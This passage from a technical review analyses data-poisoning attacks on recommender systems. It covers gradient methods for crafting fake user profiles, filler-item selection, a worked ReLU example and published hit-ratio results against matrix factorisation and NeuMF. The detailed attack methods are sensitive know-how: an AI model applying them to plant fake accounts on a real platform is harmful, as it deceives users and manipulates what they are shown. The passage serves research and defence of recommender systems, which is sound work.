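so the item moves broadly towards the fake account's own embedding. Every further rater adds to the matrix that gets inverted, which makes the move smaller, and an item with thousands of ratings hardly moves at all. A real user's score for the item then changes by the dot product of this move and the user's embedding.

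Filler items set the direction in which the target item's embedding moves, and the fake account's rating of the target causes the movement. The direction depends on the fillers because the account's embedding p_v comes from the same kind of formula, with users and items swapped, and so depends on which items the account has rated and how. If the fillers place the fake account among fans of crime films, the target moves towards those fans, whatever its genre.

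Li and colleagues set the derivative of real users' embeddings to zero, reasoning that real users' ratings do not change. This is an approximation, because when an item's embedding changes, the best embeddings for the real users who rated it change too, and then so do those of the other items they rated. The gradient therefore includes the first change in the item's embedding but omits the changes that follow from it. Fang and colleagues derive the same expressions and state more openly the assumption that the first-order conditions still hold after a tiny change in the fake ratings.

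Li and colleagues tested their attack on a MovieLens set with 20 million ratings, which they shifted to a scale from −2 to 2. They gave each fake account a random set of items and optimised only the ratings. These profiles did more damage than profiles with random items and random ratings, both to the system's predictions overall and to a chosen film's rating. In one test, the film's average predicted rating was about 0.8. An attacker who cared only about demoting the film lowered this to about −0.3, while one who also tried to leave other predictions alone lowered it to about −0.1. A second version of the attack, which kept the fake profiles statistically closer to real ones, was slightly weaker. The researchers saw a similar pattern with another fitting method, nuclear norm minimisation, on 1,000 users and 1,700 films.

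A fall in the average predicted rating does not show how many people stop seeing a film in their recommendations. Fang and colleagues later reran the attack, this time to promote ten randomly chosen items, and measured the items' HR@10. They compared it with their own attack, which optimises for the top of the list and also chooses the filler items. One dataset has 88,639 ratings of 15,442 Amazon music products by 8,844 users, and the other has 504,713 ratings of 25,229 Yelp businesses by 11,534 users.

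| Attack size | Music, Li and colleagues' attack | Music, Fang and colleagues' attack | Yelp, Li and colleagues' attack | Yelp, Fang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 0.3% | 0.0107 | 0.0543 | 0.0224 | 0.0643 |
| 0.5% | 0.0945 | 0.1521 | 0.1623 | 0.2262 |
| 1% | 0.1803 | 0.2567 | 0.4162 | 0.4415 |
| 5% | 0.5702 | 0.6021 | 0.6442 | 0.6813 |

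The better-aimed attack has its largest relative advantage over the older one when the attacker has few accounts. With 5 per cent fake accounts, the older attack does almost as well, even though it picks its filler items at random.

These hit ratios are far higher than the 0.0078 that a random attack of 5 per cent achieved against a neural recommender on MovieLens-100K, but the gap is weak evidence of how the two kinds of model differ. The average product in the music data has fewer than six ratings. A 5 per cent attack adds 442 top ratings to it, so the fake accounts supply nearly everything in both sums of the formula for q_i. The model in this experiment also trained only on filled cells, so the thousands of real users who never rated the product did not lower its predicted ratings.

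### The direct term and the term through training

Fake data can affect the attacker's loss in two ways, and Tang and colleagues separate them with the chain rule:

dL_attack/dF = ∂L_attack/∂F + (∂L_attack/∂θ*) · (∂θ*/∂F)

The direct term, ∂L_attack/∂F, is the effect of changing a fake profile while the model's trained parameters stay fixed. The other term is the effect through training, where the changed profile alters what the model learns and therefore the scores it gives real users.

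NeuMF and most other embedding models trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the method of many small corrections described for BPR-MF, use clicks only as training labels, so their direct term is zero. If the service deleted all the fake profiles right after training, every recommendation would stay the same until the next training run.

An item-based autoencoder and LightGCN also take other accounts' clicks as input. The direct term is not zero for these models, because deleting the fake profiles would change real users' scores without retraining. Mult-VAE takes only the real user's own row as input, so its direct term is zero, as in matrix factorisation.

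Whether WRMF has a nonzero direct term depends on the fitting method. With SGD, the direct term is zero. With the alternating procedure of Hu, Koren and Volinsky, the final item embeddings satisfy a formula that explicitly contains the fake clicks. Substituting that formula into the score gives an expression that depends directly on F, if the user embeddings are treated as constants.

On this basis Tang and colleagues say that Li and colleagues' gradient contains only the direct term, and that earlier attacks ignored the other term completely. That is a little unfair to Li and colleagues, who wrote their gradient as a chain rule through the trained item embeddings. The two papers describe the same derivative, differing only in whether they treat an item embedding as a learned parameter or as a formula. Either way, the gradient leaves out how the real users' embeddings change, so the main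 criticism holds. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) likewise argues that existing attacks are weaker than they could be because they neglect the two-level structure, but concedes that the repeated retraining may be too slow for large systems.

### Following the training steps

To compute the term through training exactly, Tang and colleagues differentiate the training procedure itself. Each step of SGD has the form

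θ^(l) = θ^(l−1) − α ∇_θ L_train

where α is the step size and L_train covers the real and the fake data. The fake profiles therefore enter at every step. In WRMF, the part of a step that comes from fake account v's click on target t changes the target's embedding by

2α c_vt (1 − p_v · q_t) p_v

With a step size of 0.1, a weight of 1, a fake account at (1, 0) and a target at (0, 0), one training step moves the target to (0.2, 0). The target's predicted score for a real user at (1, 0) rises from 0 to 0.2, although that user's history has not changed. The next step starts from the new position, so its effect depends on the previous one.

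The full gradient adds up the contributions of all L steps:

dL_attack/dF = Σ_l (∂L_attack/∂θ^(l)) · (∂θ^(l)/∂F)

To find the first factor in each product, the calculation starts at the end of training and works backwards:

∂L_attack/∂θ^(l) = (∂L_attack/∂θ^(l+1)) · (I − α H_l)

Here H_l is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective at step l. The bracket describes how much of a small disturbance at one step survives the next. Standard machine-learning software can differentiate automatically, but it has to keep a copy of the model from every step. Memory use and extra computing time both grow in proportion to the number of steps multiplied by the size of the model, and the attacker has to repeat the computation for each adjustment of the profiles. An approximation that tracks only the last few steps needs less memory and time, but it ignores the contributions of earlier steps.

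Tang and colleagues measured how much this approximation weakens the attack, using a small artificial dataset with 900 real users, 100 fake ones and 300 items. They simulated the real users' tastes with random lists of 20 numbers, took dot products and counted the highest as clicks, which left 88 per cent of the matrix empty. The surrogate was WRMF with 16 factors, trained for 100 steps, and the attacker adjusted the fake profiles 50 times. The exact gradient, which tracks all 100 steps, gave the target item an HR@10 of 0.568, meaning that it reached about 511 of the 900 real users. The approximate gradient, which tracks only the last 5 per cent of the steps, gave 0.368, or about 331 users, roughly 65 per cent as many. The recommender's accuracy on real users' held-out items hardly changed during the attack, so a service that monitors only accuracy might not notice the attack.

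The conditions favoured the attacker, with one fake account for every nine real users and a surrogate identical to the victim. Tang and colleagues warn that the 65 per cent may not hold for other datasets or surrogates.

The researchers repeated the test with an item-based autoencoder as the surrogate. The direct term of the gradient, which takes very little computation, was enough to produce a working attack, and adding the contributions of many training steps made the attack much stronger. Tracking all 100 steps did not give the best result, however. The researchers suspect that a slightly wrong gradient acts like noise and helps the search escape poor solutions. An exact gradient gives the best direction for a small change, but following it does not guarantee the best final profiles.

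The better gradient has made less difference on real data. Xie and colleagues reran both attacks against WRMF with fake accounts equal to 1 per cent of real users, and measured the share of users who had at least one of five target items in their top 20 recommendations.

| Attack on WRMF | HR@20, MovieLens-1M | HR@20, Gowalla |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0614 | 0.0119 |
| Random | 0.0620 | 0.0117 |
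| Li and colleagues | 0.0672 | 0.0128 |
| Tang and colleagues | 0.0743 | 0.0135 |

Gowalla is a dataset of check-ins at places such as restaurants. On MovieLens, 60 fake accounts brought a target to about 35 additional users with Li and colleagues' method and about 78 with Tang and colleagues' method. On both datasets, the methods rank as the theory predicts. But the MovieLens figures have reported spreads of 0.002 to 0.007 over ten runs, as large as some of the gaps between the figures.

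Retraining time matters more for neural recommenders because they take longer to train. When Huang and colleagues designed their attack on NeuMF, they ruled out any method that needed many rounds of training and used a separate model to estimate which filler items would be useful. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) reports that freezing the surrogate while generating profiles gave results comparable to retraining it each time, with much less computation. The surrogate takes the profiles as input, so fake ratings can influence its output even when its weights do not change.

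A gradient that takes a lot of computation makes an attack harder to design, but it does not make the victim model more robust. Wherever the fake profiles come from, the victim's own training determines their effect. Tang and colleagues, for example, designed profiles with WRMF and then trained NeuMF and several other models on them.

### A worked example

The effect of a nonlinear layer is easiest to see with embeddings of two numbers. The figures here are invented for illustration. User A has the embedding (1, 0) and user B has (0, 1). Neither has clicked the target item, whose embedding starts at (0, 0). The attacker adds n fake accounts whose filler items give them the same embedding as A, (1, 0), and each account clicks the target.

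The model fits the item's embedding by the WRMF rule, with all weights and the penalty λ set to 1 and the user embeddings held fixed. Empty cells count here, so A and B each contribute a zero that the model tries to reproduce. The matrix in the formula then has n + 2 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the item ends up at

q_t = (n / (n + 2), 0)

One fake account moves the item to (1/3, 0), and five move it to (5/7, 0).

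With a dot product, A's score for the target rises from 0 to 0.333 and then to 0.714. B's score doesn't change, because the item's embedding moved at right angles to B's. A third user, C, who joined too late to be included in the fit, has the embedding (0.5, 0), and C's score rises half as much as A's.

Now suppose the score is ReLU(p_1 + q_1 − 1), the single unit from the previous section, where p_1 and q_1 are the first numbers of the user's and the item's embeddings. The item's embedding moves as before, and only the scoring rule is different.

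| Fake accounts | Item's first number | A, either score | C, dot product | C, ReLU unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.357 | 0.214 |

A's scores are the same under both rules, and B's score stays at 0 under both. The rules give different scores for C, who shares only some of the taste that the fake accounts imitate. With the ReLU unit, the first two fake accounts don't change C's score, but the third takes the attack past a threshold and raises the score by 0.1, twice the 0.05 it adds with the dot product. If the attacker kept adding accounts, C's score would approach 0.5 under both rules.

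A ReLU can make a model either less or more sensitive to an additional fake account, depending on where a user-item pair lies. It can also make an attack harder to plan. While C's unit is in its flat region, its gradient is zero, so an attacker can't tell from the gradient that two more accounts would have an effect.

Recommendation lists have thresholds too, even when a plain dot product produces the scores. If the tenth item on A's list scores 0.65, three fake accounts leave the target off the list and five put it on. This may explain the steep rise Fang and colleagues saw between attack sizes of 0.3 and 0.5 per cent. In the music data, going from about 27 to 44 fake accounts raised the hit ratio of Li and colleagues' attack almost ninefold, although the model had no nonlinear layer.

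The training objective can matter as much as the scoring rule. Suppose 100 real users sit at A's position instead of one, and none has clicked the target. Each contributes a zero, so five fake accounts now move the item only to 5/106, or 0.047. But with Hu and colleagues' weight of 41 for a single viewing, the same five accounts move it to 205/306, or 0.67. The weighting that helps the model learn from scarce real clicks also magnifies the effect of fake ones. Either a neural recommender or matrix factorisation can therefore appear more vulnerable in a comparison for reasons unrelated to nonlinearity, such as a different weight on clicks or a different number of sampled empty cells.

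### What happens to the shared weights

The example fits the item's embedding with one rule and scores it with another. A real NeuMF trains its embeddings and network together, and updates its embeddings through the ReLU layers. If a fake account and the target item fall into a unit's flat region, the fake click doesn't move the item's embedding through that unit, and neither do the zeros of real users in the same region. A network has many units with different flat regions, so no simple formula like n / (n + 2) gives the item's final position.

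The example also keeps the constant fixed at −1, whereas a trained network learns this constant and all its other weights from the poisoned data. Suppose the fake clicks shifted the constant to −0.8. With one fake account, C's score for the target would then be 0.033 instead of 0. B's score for an unrelated film with a first number of 0.9 would also rise from 0 to 0.1, although no fake account clicked that film or resembles B. A shift to −1.2 would instead nearly undo the attack on C, leaving a score of 0.014 after five fake accounts.

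Matrix factorisation has no weights shared by every user-item pair, so fake clicks can spread beyond the target only through accounts and items with something in common. Real users' embeddings adjust to the items, and the items' embeddings adjust to the users in turn. In a neural recommender, a change to the shared weights can move the score of every pair at once.

In Xie and colleagues' MovieLens data, 60 fake accounts with 38 clicks each supply only about 1 per cent of the clicks that determine the network's shared weights. An average film in the same data has about 70 clicks, so if all 60 accounts click the target, they supply nearly half of the clicks that determine its embedding. Judging by click counts alone, fake accounts should be able to change the target's embedding far more easily than the shared weights. However, a crafted profile may have more influence than an ordinary one,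 and even a small change in the shared weights can alter many users' recommendation lists.

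## The view that neural recommenders are more exposed

Supporters of this view argue that a flexible model learns rare patterns more easily, including those in fake profiles, and that neural recommenders are unstable on sparse data. They add that attacks designed for linear models understate the danger because they are not designed around how the network works. In *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles*, Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2020) complained that research had not yet examined how fake profiles affect deep recommenders. A year later, Huang and colleagues published an attack designed for NeuMF. Their experiments provide the most detailed evidence for the view.

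### Flexible models and rare patterns

A group of fake accounts is a rare pattern in the data. Suppose 47 fake accounts in MovieLens-100K all click on crime films and one documentary that hardly any real user has seen. Matrix factorisation has to fit this combination with dot products, so raising the documentary's score for one kind of user changes its score for everyone else in proportion to their embeddings. Most of those users never clicked on the documentary, so fitting the fake accounts increases the model's errors on real data. A network with ReLU layers can raise the score for users who resemble the fake accounts and barely change it for others, so it can fit the fake clicks with less loss of accuracy on real ones.

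In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2022) claim more broadly that deep recommenders can inherit deep neural networks' vulnerability to small changes in their input. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) repeats this claim and infers that carefully crafted fake profiles could have a disproportionately large effect.

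Neither argument shows a difference from matrix factorisation. The small version of NeuMF described earlier has as many embedding parameters as a matrix factorisation model with 24 factors, and its network adds less than 1 per cent more. If NeuMF fits rare patterns more easily, the reason must be how it combines the embeddings rather than how many parameters it has. Matrix factorisation can also easily fit fake clicks on an obscure item, because the item has its own embedding and few real clicks constrain it.

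The claim about inherited vulnerability is based on attacks that alter the input of a trained model, such as small changes to an image's pixels that can make a neural network misclassify it. Fan and colleagues themselves distinguish such attacks from poisoning, which changes the training data. NeuMF's input is only the identity of a user and an item, and a fake account cannot make a small change to that. Sensitivity to small changes is also not unique to deep networks. *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that slight changes to a recommender's latent factors can ruin its recommendations.

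### Instability on sparse data

Huang and colleagues argue that a less stable system is easier to compromise. A neural recommender's lists can vary considerably from one training to the next, which they attribute to sparse data and the randomness of training, so they trained the victim model 30 times for each result and averaged the hit ratios.

In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, Oh et al. (2022) measured how much changing a single training interaction affects a model's recommendations. They trained a model, changed one interaction, and retrained it with the same random starting values and the same order of training. Any difference between the two sets of recommendations therefore came from the changed interaction. They compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list. It is 1 for identical rankings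 and about 0.5 for randomly shuffled ones.

They tested four neural sequence models on datasets including Foursquare, which has 192,602 check-ins by 2,106 users at 5,597 places. From Foursquare, they removed either a random interaction or one chosen by CASPER, their method for finding an interaction that is followed by many others involving the same user or item.

| Model | Overlap after removing a random interaction | Overlap after removing CASPER's choice |
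|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.780 | 0.771 |
| TiSASRec | 0.912 | 0.845 |
| JODIE | 0.832 | 0.790 |
| LatentCross | 0.934 | 0.666 |

LatentCross was the most stable model when the changed interaction was selected at random and the least stable when it was selected using CASPER. Across the datasets, even a random change altered the rankings of all users, while standard measures of accuracy hardly changed. Oh and colleagues give two reasons for this instability. A changed interaction alters one training step, and every later step starts from a slightly different model. Training also rewards the model only for ranking the user's actual next item highly, so the order of the other items is only loosely determined. An attacker's target is usually one of those other items, so the second reason is the best argument that instability makes neural recommenders more exposed. *FINEST* (2024) later proposed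 a form of fine-tuning to keep rankings stable when a small share of the training interactions changes.

The experiment did not include matrix factorisation, but both reasons also apply to it if the service trains it with SGD. Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021), in *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, had already found matrix factorisation unstable in a related sense. They trained each model ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting values, and compared the top-10 lists using the Jaccard index, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For BPR-MF, the index was 0.78 on MovieLens-1M, so nearly nine items out of ten stayed the same. On BookCrossing, a set of book ratings, it was 0.28, or between four and five items out of ten. Another form of matrix factorisation scored only 0.05 on BookCrossing, or about one item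 in ten.

The effect was stronger for unpopular items. Training rarely updates their embeddings, which therefore keep much of their random starting values. These are also the items an attacker is most likely to want to promote. The results show that a recommender can be unstable without a neural network, although they are not directly comparable with those of Oh and colleagues, who held the starting values fixed and changed the data.

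Instability also helps an attacker less than it may appear. If one extra click reshuffles everyone's list unpredictably, a given item is about as likely to fall as to rise. To promote an item, the attacker needs a rise that persists after retraining. Huang and colleagues' hit ratios, averaged over 30 trainings, test for such a rise, so they are more relevant here than any measure of how much the lists change.

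### The poison model

To avoid repeated retraining, Huang and colleagues built a "poison model", a copy of NeuMF that behaves as though the attack had already succeeded. They used it to infer what the fake accounts' histories should look like.

The copy needs an objective that reflects the attacker's goal. With L_u for the current top-K list of real user u, t for the target item and ŷ for the model's scores, the loss for one user is

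l_u = max( min_(i in L_u) ln ŷ_ui − ln ŷ_ut, −κ )

The difference inside the brackets compares the target with the last item on the list, and it is positive while the target scores lower. Once the target overtakes that item by a margin of κ, raising its score further for users who already see it no longer reduces the loss. Huang and colleagues set κ to 1, which corresponds to a score about 2.7 times that of the last item.

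The method creates one fake profile at a time:

1. It adds a fake account that has clicked only the target, and trains the copy in the ordinary way.
2. It continues training with a combined objective, L_train + λG. The first term keeps the copy accurate on real data. G adds up the losses l_u of the real users who have not clicked the target, together with a penalty on large predicted scores for the fake account.
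3. It computes the altered copy's scores for the fake account and takes the highest-scoring items as fillers.
4. It lowers the weight of the items it has just used, so that the next fake profile contains different ones.

The third step assumes that if the altered copy predicts that the fake account would click certain items, adding those clicks to the real data will push an ordinary NeuMF towards the same altered state. The reasoning is that a trained recommender gives high scores to items a user has clicked. Huang and colleagues do not prove this assumption, and they describe the whole procedure as a set of heuristics.

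### Results on three datasets

Besides the two MovieLens datasets, Huang and colleagues used one from the music service Last.fm. After filtering, it has 36,626 interactions between 701 users and 1,594 artists. For each of the two smaller datasets, they chose ten random targets and ten unpopular ones (fewer than 6 ratings on MovieLens-100K and fewer than 12 on Last.fm). On MovieLens-1M they used five of each. They compared their attack with random and bandwagon profiles and with Li and colleagues' attack, which was designed for matrix factorisation. They ran every attack against NeuMF. With fake accounts equal to 5 per cent of real users, HR@10 was as follows.

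| Dataset and targets | No attack | Random | Bandwagon | Designed for matrix factorisation | Designed for NeuMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, random | 0.0025 | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0090 | 0.0151 |
| MovieLens-100K, unpopular | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 | 0.0033 | 0.0206 |
| Last.fm, random | 0.0024 | 0.0216 | 0.0176 | 0.0210 | 0.0243 |
| Last.fm, unpopular | 0.0003 | 0.0118 | 0.0094 | 0.0118 | 0.0161 |
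| MovieLens-1M, random | 0.0017 | 0.0069 | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | 0.0099 |
| MovieLens-1M, unpopular | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0034 | 0.0029 | 0.0060 |

The attack designed for NeuMF has the highest hit ratio in every row. Its advantage is largest for unpopular films on MovieLens-100K, where 47 fake accounts put a film that nobody saw before on about 19 users' lists. The attack designed for matrix factorisation reached about 3 users. For random films, the two attacks reached about 14 and 8 users.

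On Last.fm, the tailored attack got a random artist recommended to about 17 of the 701 users, compared with about 15 for an attack with randomly chosen fillers. This gap of 0.27 percentage points is small compared with the standard deviation across the ten target artists, which was 1.09 points for the tailored attack and 0.98 for the random one.

Huang and colleagues suggest that Last.fm is more vulnerable because it is sparser. Its interactions fill 3.3 per cent of the user-item table, compared with 4.5 per cent for MovieLens-1M and 6 per cent for MovieLens-100K. The tailored attack multiplied the hit ratio of random targets by about 10 on Last.fm and by about 6 on both MovieLens sets, even though MovieLens-1M is sparser than MovieLens-100K. Only the Last.fm result therefore clearly supports the sparsity explanation. Random profiles also multiplied the hit ratio on Last.fm by 9, so an attacker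 needed to know almost nothing about the network to exploit the vulnerability, whatever its cause.

All the hit ratios are low in absolute terms. Even in the tailored attack's best result, 35 fake accounts on Last.fm gained a random artist about 15 additional users. On MovieLens-1M, 302 fake accounts gained a random film about 50. In every row, the attack gained fewer real users than it used fake accounts. With only five fake accounts on MovieLens-100K, the tailored attack raised the hit ratio of random films from 0.0025 to 0.0034, less than one additional user on average. Later attacks have aimed to use far fewer fake accounts, and *IndirectAD* (2025) reports promoting items on three recommender models with fake accounts equal to as little as 0.05 per cent of users.

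### Less knowledge, a different depth and a detector

The main experiments gave the attacker full knowledge, so Huang and colleagues tested whether the tailored attack's advantage depended on it. On MovieLens-1M, they let the attacker see only 30 per cent of the ratings and again used 5 per cent fake accounts. For random films, the tailored attack's hit ratio fell only from 0.0099 to 0.0092, while the bandwagon attack's fell from 0.0080 to 0.0060 and that of the attack designed for matrix factorisation fell from 0.0060 to 0.0040. The results were similar when the attacker saw all the ratings of only 30 per cent of users.

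In another test, the victim model had a different number of layers from what the attacker had assumed. For random targets on MovieLens-100K, the tailored profiles did as well as before, with a hit ratio of 0.0150. For unpopular targets, their hit ratio fell by about a third, from 0.0206 to 0.0141, but was still far higher than the next best attack's 0.0035. On Last.fm, the result depended on the share of fake accounts. With 5 per cent, the tailored attack led for random artists, at 0.0214 against 0.0189 for random profiles. With 1 per cent, it came last, at 0.0022, and the attack designed for matrix factorisation came first, at 0.0028. These tests show that the profiles can work on a somewhat different NeuMF, but not how they would affect a model with no multilayer branch.

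Huang and colleagues also had the service remove suspected fake accounts before training. Their detector classified accounts using statistics of their ratings, then checked for items with suspiciously many top ratings. They trained a separate version for each attack. The detector gave these results on MovieLens-100K, with 5 per cent fake accounts and random targets.

| Attack | Fake accounts missed | Real users wrongly removed | HR@10 after removal |
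|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.0020 |
| Bandwagon | 1.3% | 0.08% | 0.0019 |
| Designed for matrix factorisation | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.0031 |
| Designed for NeuMF | 23.4% | 12.9% | 0.0067 |

The detector cut the tailored attack's hit ratio by more than half, but the ratio was still 2.7 times its original level. It also removed the data of about 122 real users. With 1 per cent fake accounts or fewer, the tailored attack no longer had any advantage over the simple ones. The detector examines only ratings, not the recommender, so its failures reflect the form of the profiles rather than a weakness of neural models, and the same profiles would have been just as hard to detect if the service had used matrix factorisation.

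### The missing victim

These experiments show that fake profiles can manipulate NeuMF and that an attack designed for NeuMF works better on it than one designed for another model. Huang and colleagues did not attack matrix factorisation, so their results don't show whether NeuMF is more exposed. Their comparison for random targets on MovieLens-100K, with 5 per cent fake accounts, is as follows.

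| | Victim: NeuMF | Victim: matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack designed for matrix factorisation | 0.0090 | not measured |
| Attack designed for NeuMF | 0.0151 | not measured |

A fair comparison would use the best known attack on each model, which means comparing 0.0151 with the upper right cell. If that cell were 0.03, matrix factorisation would be the more exposed model, even though the attack designed for it does relatively badly on NeuMF. Tailoring an attack to its target helps on any kind of model. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that attacks optimised for matrix factorisation, association rules or graphs typically do better than generic ones on the systems they were made for.

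The gap between 0.0090 and 0.0151 may not be due to nonlinearity either. Huang and colleagues attribute it to NeuMF's additional nonlinear structure, which Li and colleagues' older attack does not take into account. But that attack optimised explicit ratings of randomly chosen items, and Huang and colleagues trained NeuMF on ones and zeros, which cannot represent such ratings. This could explain why the older attack did little better than random profiles on MovieLens-100K and slightly worse on Last.fm. On MovieLens-1M it also did worse than the bandwagon attack, a rule of thumb that uses no model.

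Huang and colleagues left out Fang and colleagues' stronger attack on matrix factorisation, which had clearly outperformed the older one on small budgets, because applying it to NCF would have required a new mathematical derivation. They could still have used it to design fake profiles on matrix factorisation and then trained NeuMF on them, as they did with the older attack. It is therefore plausible that attacks designed for linear models understate the danger to neural ones, but the estimate of how much they understate it depends on an old attack that was poorly suited to the data.

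### An early study with a dot-product victim

Another early paper, *Towards Poisoning the Neural Collaborative Filtering-Based Recommender Systems*, is relevant to this view because of its title. Zhang, Lou and colleagues also present their work as the first on the subject. They chose 30 products to promote in data on 1,000 Amazon users and 5,100 beauty products. With 50 fake accounts, their attack achieved a hit ratio of 4.83 per cent in lists of 30 items, while an attack in which each account bought one target and several popular products achieved 0.00 per cent. With 300 fake accounts, the figures were 40.2 and 5.36 per cent. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper also gives 2.17 per cent for what appears to be the same setting as the 4.83 per cent.

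Zhang and colleagues also tried to disrupt recommendations in general. They measured accuracy by comparing users' recommendation lists after the attack with those from before it. With 5 per cent fake accounts, the lists of ten Amazon test users lost 60 per cent of their accuracy. On data about who follows whom on Twitter, the loss was 17.7 per cent. The same number of random fake profiles caused losses of only about 0.1 per cent on both datasets.

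The victim model in these experiments takes the dot product of the user and item embeddings and applies softmax, which does not change the order of the items. It has no hidden layer or ReLU, so although it is called neural, in this report's terms it is matrix factorisation trained with an objective like NeuMF's. The results are evidence that an optimised attack can work well on a dot product, but they don't show whether a nonlinear score is more exposed.

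The two studies also disagree about unpopular items. On MovieLens-100K, Huang and colleagues' attack promoted unpopular films more successfully than random ones. They suggest this is because an unpopular film has fewer related films that rise with it and compete for the same places. Zhang and colleagues found unpopular films harder to promote than random ones, and attribute this to the same lack of connections, which gives the attacker fewer links to real users. The studies used different models, attacks and list lengths, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement. The best evidence that neural recommenders are especially easy to manipulate through rare items is the increase from 0 to 0.0206 in Huang and colleagues' study, so the disagreement weakens that argument.

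### Two versions of NeuMF

Wang and Du, who repeated the claim about inherited vulnerability in their 2025 paper, also report results that make the claim harder to apply. They attacked two modified versions of NeuMF that take a user's ratings and personal details, such as age and occupation, as input. One version combines the ratings and details in a single network before it processes the item. The other also passes the personal details directly to the later layers.

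On MovieLens-100K, the best attack on the first version gave a hit ratio of 0.1336 in lists of five, against 0.0046 for the second. On a sample of 604 users from MovieLens-1M, the figures were 0.4087 and 0.0034. Wang and Du explain that the second version can rely on the personal details, so it depends less on ratings and fake ratings influence it less. The versions also represent items differently, so the experiment does not isolate this cause. The attack was also unstable, with little or no effect at most of the six training stages that Wang and Du checked.

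Both versions are nonlinear and both are called NeuMF, yet their hit ratios differ by a factor of 29 on one dataset and 120 on the other. Because models within one neural family can differ this much, it is risky to judge how exposed neural recommenders are in general from a single victim model, as in Huang and colleagues' study.

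## The view that nonlinearity weakens crafted profiles

Supporters of the opposite view also start from the flexibility of neural recommenders. An attacker optimises a fake profile using one model's measure of similarity between users and items. A second model may compute similarity differently, so that the filler items link the target item to fewer real users than the attacker calculated. In the worked example, the first two fake accounts raised user C's score under the dot product but not under the ReLU unit. The attacker could design the profiles on a neural network instead, but supporters argue that this takes more computation and gives less reliable results.

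*Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) considered it "doubtful" that older attacks, each tailored to one kind of model, would work on deep recommenders. Xie and colleagues likewise describe new models as a challenge for attacks that use one fixed surrogate. The more specific claim that NCF is more robust than matrix factorisation comes from a 2019 experiment.

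### The UNAttack experiment

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, designed fake profiles for a nearest-neighbour recommender and then trained BPR-MF and NCF on them. They call their attack UNAttack. The nearest-neighbour recommender has no embeddings. It compares users' ratings by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and computes

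score(u, i) = Σ_v sim(u, v) r_vi

where r_vi is user v's rating of item i and the sum covers those of user u's 30 nearest neighbours who rated the item. A fake account f can affect user u only by becoming one of these neighbours, so the attacker's loss for each user has two parts:

l_u = (1 − w) Σ_v σ(sim(u, v) − sim(u, f)) + w Σ_i σ(score(u, i) − score(u, t))

The first sum covers the user's current neighbours and falls as the fake account becomes more similar to the user than those neighbours are. The second covers the items on the user's list and falls as the target t overtakes them. The weight w was between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on the dataset.

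Chen and colleagues built one fake profile at a time. They let its ratings take any value, followed the gradient of the loss, and kept the items with the highest values as fillers. They then gave each filler a rating typical of real users and gave the target item the highest possible rating. Each profile had as many fillers as an average user has ratings, which was 106 on MovieLens-100K, 23 on FilmTrust (film ratings by 1,508 users) and 10 on a set of Amazon video ratings by 2,378 users.

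Both victim models had 20-dimensional embeddings. The table gives HR@20 for three attack sizes. The co-visitation attack is an older method whose filler items are often rated together with the target.

| Dataset | Profiles | BPR-MF, 0.5% | BPR-MF, 1% | BPR-MF, 2% | NCF, 0.5% | NCF, 1% | NCF, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | None | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
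| FilmTrust | Random | 0.0055 | 0.0071 | 0.0079 | 0.0087 | 0.0098 | 0.0312 |
| FilmTrust | Co-visitation | 0.0162 | 0.1939 | 0.2164 | 0.0243 | 0.0854 | 0.0981 |
| FilmTrust | UNAttack | 0.0942 | 0.2266 | 0.2565 | 0.0668 | 0.2042 | 0.2223 |
| MovieLens | None | 0.0052 | 0.0052 | 0.0052 | 0.0079 | 0.0079 | 0.0079 |
| MovieLens | Random | 0.0052 | 0.0128 | 0.0173 | 0.0079 | 0.0085 | 0.0154 |
| MovieLens | Co-visitation | 0.0082 | 0.0130 | 0.0189 | 0.0079 | 0.0090 | 0.0169 |
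| MovieLens | UNAttack | 0.0115 | 0.0159 | 0.0247 | 0.0113 | 0.0184 | 0.0247 |
| Amazon video | None | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0055 | 0.0055 | 0.0055 |
| Amazon video | Random | 0.0174 | 0.0874 | 0.0132 | 0.0142 | 0.0157 | 0.0652 |
| Amazon video | Co-visitation | 0.0562 | 0.2890 | 0.3443 | 0.0981 | 0.1519 | 0.1657 |
| Amazon video | UNAttack | 0.0993 | 0.3651 | 0.4082 | 0.1167 | 0.2946 | 0.3260 |

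### How much more robust was NCF?

Chen and colleagues conclude that NCF is more robust than BPR-MF. They cite the Amazon data with 2 per cent fake accounts, where UNAttack multiplied BPR-MF's hit ratio by about 123 and NCF's by about 59. But the hit ratios before the attack were different, 0.0033 for BPR-MF and 0.0055 for NCF. If BPR-MF had also started from 0.0055, the same final hit ratio would have been a multiple of only 74. The 48 fake accounts brought the target to about 960 additional users with BPR-MF and about 760 with NCF. The attacker therefore gained about a fifth less on NCF, where the target still reached almost a third of all users.

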